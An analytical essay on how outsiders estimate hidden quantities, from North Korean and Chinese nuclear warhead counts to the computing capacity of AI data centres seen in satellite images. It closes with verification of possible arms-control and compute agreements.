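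(1,770 × 0.7 ÷ 20) + (63 × 0.8 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 62 + 14 = 76 bombs

Subtracting the six devices that North Korea exploded in tests leaves 70. Albright's software repeated the calculation thousands of times with different values from each range. The median was 72 weapons, and 90% of the results were between 55 and 96.

The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about design. The same uranium would make 83 bombs at 15 kilograms each, but only 50 at 25 kilograms. Albright regards 72 as an upper limit because North Korea has probably moved beyond simple bombs. Thermonuclear weapons usually need more uranium, and a bomb that combines uranium and plutonium uses some of the country's scarce plutonium. When Albright averages three possible arsenals, the estimate falls to about 45, more than a third below 72, with the same assumed stock of material.

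Kristensen and Korda's figures of 90 possible warheads and about 60 assembled ones are just as sensitive to assumptions. Independent estimates put the enriched uranium stock at 330 to 1,860 kilograms. At 20 kilograms a bomb, that would make 16 to 93 bombs before any losses, or 12 to 65 after Albright's deduction. A plutonium stock of about 40 kilograms would add roughly 11. A total of 90 would therefore require either a uranium stock near the top of the range or bombs that use unusually little uranium.

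Nearly all of the estimated arsenal thus depends on uranium that no outsider has measured. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* pages state that there is no firm evidence that North Korea has produced highly enriched uranium, but also repeat the estimate that it has enough material for up to 90 warheads.

Analysts use judgement rather than calculation to get from 90 possible warheads to 60 assembled ones. They consider North Korea's tests and the missiles that outsiders have seen, and their estimate can change quickly. Kristensen and Korda, in *North Korean nuclear forces*, put the arsenal at about 30 warheads in January 2023. A year later, they put it at 50. Albright's estimates for simple bombs had been growing by only about six a year, so most of that increase probably came from a change in the analysts' judgement.

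### Launchers, photographs and private remarks

For China, analysts rely more on counting launchers. Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of the 300 launchers for the DF-26, a medium-range missile, have a nuclear role, which gives 100 warheads. They also assume that each of 28 mobile DF-41 missiles carries three warheads, which gives 84. Their estimate would be 50 warheads higher if half the DF-26 launchers were nuclear, and 56 lower if each DF-41 carried only one warhead.

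Fissile material provides a rough check on their total of 620 warheads. An appendix to their chapter estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of military plutonium, give or take 0.6. A government source told Albright that a North Korean plutonium bomb contained four kilograms. If Chinese warheads use the same amount, which is only a guess, China has enough for about 725. An arsenal of 620 is therefore plausible, but one of 1,500 would probably require new plutonium. This is one reason analysts would like China to resume its civilian plutonium reports.

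Outsiders can estimate a weapon's size from a photograph but may not be able to tell whether it is real. In March 2023 North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting ten small warheads. Albright estimated from a photograph that they were 40 to 45 centimetres across, but Kristensen and Korda warn that they may have been mock-ups.

Leaks are useful but hard for readers to check. American officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. The officials may have had their own reasons for sharing this information. Partly because of it, the two analysts now think China may have deployed about 34 warheads, an estimate they say carries considerable uncertainty.

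### How accurate are the estimates?

The best test of outside estimates is the United States, which published its warhead total after others had estimated it. The Pentagon's fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), gave a total of 5,113 warheads. An estimate made in February 2009 was off by 87 warheads, or less than 2 per cent, according to Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, and a later estimate was closer.

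A second test came a few years later, when a US official gave a percentage reduction that implied a stockpile of 4,063 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had estimated 4,650 and asked whether the percentage was right. The official had made a mistake, and the corrected reduction of "approximately 85%" implied about 4,688, according to FAS's *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*. The difference of 38 makes the estimate look a little better than it should, since any stockpile between about 4,530 and 4,840 would round to 85 per cent. Still, the estimate was good enough for outsiders to catch an error in an official statement about a secret number.

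However, the American stockpile was unusually easy to estimate. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut its 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and in December 2007 the White House announced that it had done so. Outsiders had no such hints about dismantlement, and their estimates of it were badly wrong. Nobody can measure the error in estimates for states that have never published a total.

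For Russia, the only estimate available for comparison is the 4,600 warheads given by the head of US Strategic Command, which is 200 more than Kristensen and Korda's. The two estimates nearly match on long-range forces, at 2,600 and 2,606 warheads respectively, so the disagreement is about short-range weapons, where the commander's figures imply 2,000 and Kristensen and Korda estimate 1,794. Most of the missiles, ships and aircraft that would deliver these short-range weapons can also carry conventional warheads, so counting launchers does not show which estimate is right.

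The two totals differ by about 4 per cent, which is reassuring, but both could contain the same mistake because Kristensen and Korda use American government reports among their sources.

### China's silo fields

In June 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute reported that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, the following month, and an analyst at a US Air Force research institute soon found a third in Inner Mongolia. China had not announced any of them. The researchers found all three in commercial satellite images, which showed sites laid out in a regular grid, many of them under inflatable domes like those at a Chinese missile training area.

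The images showed where the silos were, how many China was building and how fast the work was going. They also showed that China was no longer content with a few dozen long-range missiles, despite its officials' talk of a "minimum" force. But a closed silo looks the same from above whether it is loaded or empty, so photographs cannot confirm the 150 warheads that Kristensen and Korda assign to the fields. The Pentagon's count of loaded silos probably depends on classified intelligence.

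China might leave some silos empty because an attacker would have to aim at all of them. The United States planned a similar scheme in the late 1970s, which would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, but dropped it in 1981.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Analysts can estimate the size of a data centre much as they estimate the size of an arsenal. Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans in satellite images, then use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the units can remove. Dividing this figure by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for other equipment, gives the number of chips.

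At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Where Epoch could check its model against other figures, the estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures, although Epoch had used some of the same data to adjust the model. It expects about four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made larger errors, such as calculating an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

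Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) dates each stage of work on a data centre that Huawei is building at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In June 2025 coloured blurs over the cooling fans showed that they were turning, so Epoch judged that the first building was in operation. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

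No image shows the chips themselves. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Epoch also assumed that the buildings were about 76 per cent full, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. If they were completely full, their capacity would equal that of about 107,000 H100s.

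Other evidence supports the estimate of the site's power. Epoch calculated that the three working buildings and a fourth that was nearly ready could support 286 megawatts. Xataka reports that Epoch compared this with the capacities of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). These checks would expose a large error in the power estimate, but they don't show which chips Huawei installed.

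Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are doing. Huawei could be using them to train a model, answer questions from millions of phone users or analyse radar data for the army, and the fans would turn in the same way. Epoch names Huawei as Horinger's owner but lists no users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) does list users for the much larger site in Tennessee that Epoch compares with Horinger: Anthropic, Cursor and the site's owner, SpaceXAI. Those names presumably came from the companies rather than from satellite images.

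Estimates for a whole country are less certain still. Epoch estimates that its database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total capacity, made by two writers who did not share their figures. One added up chip supplies and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. The other added up the work that chips do and got 2.8 million. The second estimate assumes that 20 per cent of the chips are in use at any moment. It would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent, so the close agreement may be luck.

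### Telling military from civilian use

Missile silos and data centres are both easy to photograph, but a silo has only one purpose, while a data centre can have military or civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe sort dual-use technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely armies and industry use the technology.

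| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Missile silos | Warships |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment | Biotechnology |

A technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. American satellites could find the sites but could not show what each rocket was for. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger, while missiles had moved into silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change, along with better satellites, made it possible to limit missiles without inspections.

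Biotechnology is the hardest field to verify. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. A satellite image would not show what the fermenter is making, and an inspector might learn far more than the owner wanted to reveal.

Vaynman and Volpe do not classify AI chips, because their data cover weapons and delivery vehicles rather than components. Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology. They are big, need a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, so they are fairly easy to find. But the same cluster may be used for online shopping, scientific research and spying. Under Vaynman and Volpe's definitions, that makes AI chips much more like fermenters than silos, because finding the building does not reveal whether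 its use is military. Horinger illustrates the difference.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that only some advances in sensors and software make agreements easier to check. If a state can see more from its own satellites, it can accept more agreements without asking a rival to let inspectors in, and the rival loses nothing it was not already losing. Better sensors can create problems when checking requires the rival's cooperation. A more powerful sensor inside a factory will detect more cheating, but it will also collect more secrets unless the factory's owner can confirm what it records.

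Daley applies this argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and provide records of how their chips were used. Even if the records contained only totals, a rival could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could assemble more computing power. The rival could learn more by combining the records with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and equipment shipments. It could also store the records and analyse them again in a few years with better AI.

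Daley argues that what a rival can already see makes each additional disclosure more dangerous. A government that feared this would hand over less. The other side would then be less sure that the government was complying and would ask for more disclosure, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. Daley concludes that technically better monitoring can make agreement harder, whereas Vaynman considers what a state can observe on its own mostly helpful.

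Daley gives a plausible mechanism but no case in which better analysis caused an agreement to fail. The nearest example is from early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. But Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, so better instruments might not have closed the gap. Satellites later helped the same two governments limit their missiles.

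Daley's proposed solution is "filterability", meaning the inspected side should be able to check which facts leave the building and what happens to them. Researchers have reduced leakage in a few small verification tasks, but Daley admits nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

### What is an unverified statement worth?

An unverified statement is more credible if outsiders could catch a lie. Suppose outsiders see a 50 per cent chance that a government has stopped making plutonium for weapons. If it has stopped, there is an 80 per cent chance it will say so. If it hasn't, and could lie safely, there is a 60 per cent chance it will claim to have stopped. Its announcement should then raise their confidence that it has stopped only from 50 to 57 per cent. But if satellites would probably expose the lie, a government still making plutonium might risk it only 20 per cent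 of the time. The same announcement, still without any inspection, should then raise their confidence to 80 per cent.

A satellite image let outsiders check Elon Musk's statement that the Colossus 2 data centre had reached one gigawatt. The image, published by Epoch, showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By August 2026 Epoch put the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts, so Musk's figure was premature rather than invented. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found mismatches between announcements and images at an earlier Musk site in Memphis and at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

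Outside estimates can expose only large lies. If Epoch's figures are usually within a factor of 1.4, a company could say a site uses 100 megawatts when it actually uses 75 or 130, and outsiders couldn't clearly disprove the claim from an image. Similarly, no outsider could prove Russia wrong if it announced either 4,400 or 4,600 warheads.

Even a vague statement can be useful if it refers to something others have disclosed. In 2004 China's foreign ministry said China had the smallest arsenal of the nuclear-weapon states. Britain had already declared fewer than 200 operationally available warheads, so Kristensen took the statement to suggest that China had fewer than 200 as well. But such statements go out of date. If current estimates are roughly right, China now has more than twice as many warheads as Britain, and nothing obliged it to update its statement.

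Claims that an arsenal has no hidden part deserve more suspicion. In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called France "completely transparent" because it had no weapons outside its operational arsenal. Kristensen thought France probably had a few spare warheads. Promises about the future are even weaker, because there is nothing to photograph when a government makes them. Britain apparently never carried out its promised cut to 180 warheads.

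Despite these weaknesses, outsiders can learn something from a voluntary figure that they could not have worked out themselves, as they did from the American dismantlement figures. A government is also unlikely to invent a figure that embarrasses it, such as a slow rate of dismantlement.

### Does being watched encourage openness?

A government that knows its rivals can see something has less reason to keep it secret. China did not confirm what its new silos were for when researchers found them in satellite images, but at its parade in September 2025 it displayed equipment for loading a long-range missile, the DF-31B, into silos. Others had already counted the silos by then, so the display revealed little. It also let China take credit for a force that it might otherwise have seemed to be hiding. Outsiders cannot tell whether the satellite images influenced China's decision to display the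 equipment.

Huawei itself announced the Horinger campus, and in September 2026 a local government notice reported progress on the fourth building. Epoch used the notice to estimate when that building would open. Companies want customers to know that they have capacity, and local officials like to publicise investment, so both had reasons to disclose this information even without satellite monitoring.

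In 1995 American satellites detected India's preparations for a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. But seeing the evidence also helped India learn what to hide. When it prepared to test again in 1998, engineers worked largely at night and moved equipment back before satellites passed overhead. The explosions that May took American intelligence by surprise.

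Chips are easier to hide than a test site, and American export controls give buyers in China a strong reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total capacity. Smuggled chips can go into smaller data centres, which Epoch is less likely to notice, or into buildings that already hold legal chips.

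Trade records sometimes reveal activity that satellites cannot. Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China in 2024 and 2025, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia. Epoch considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. It could make the comparison only because China had published its import figures.
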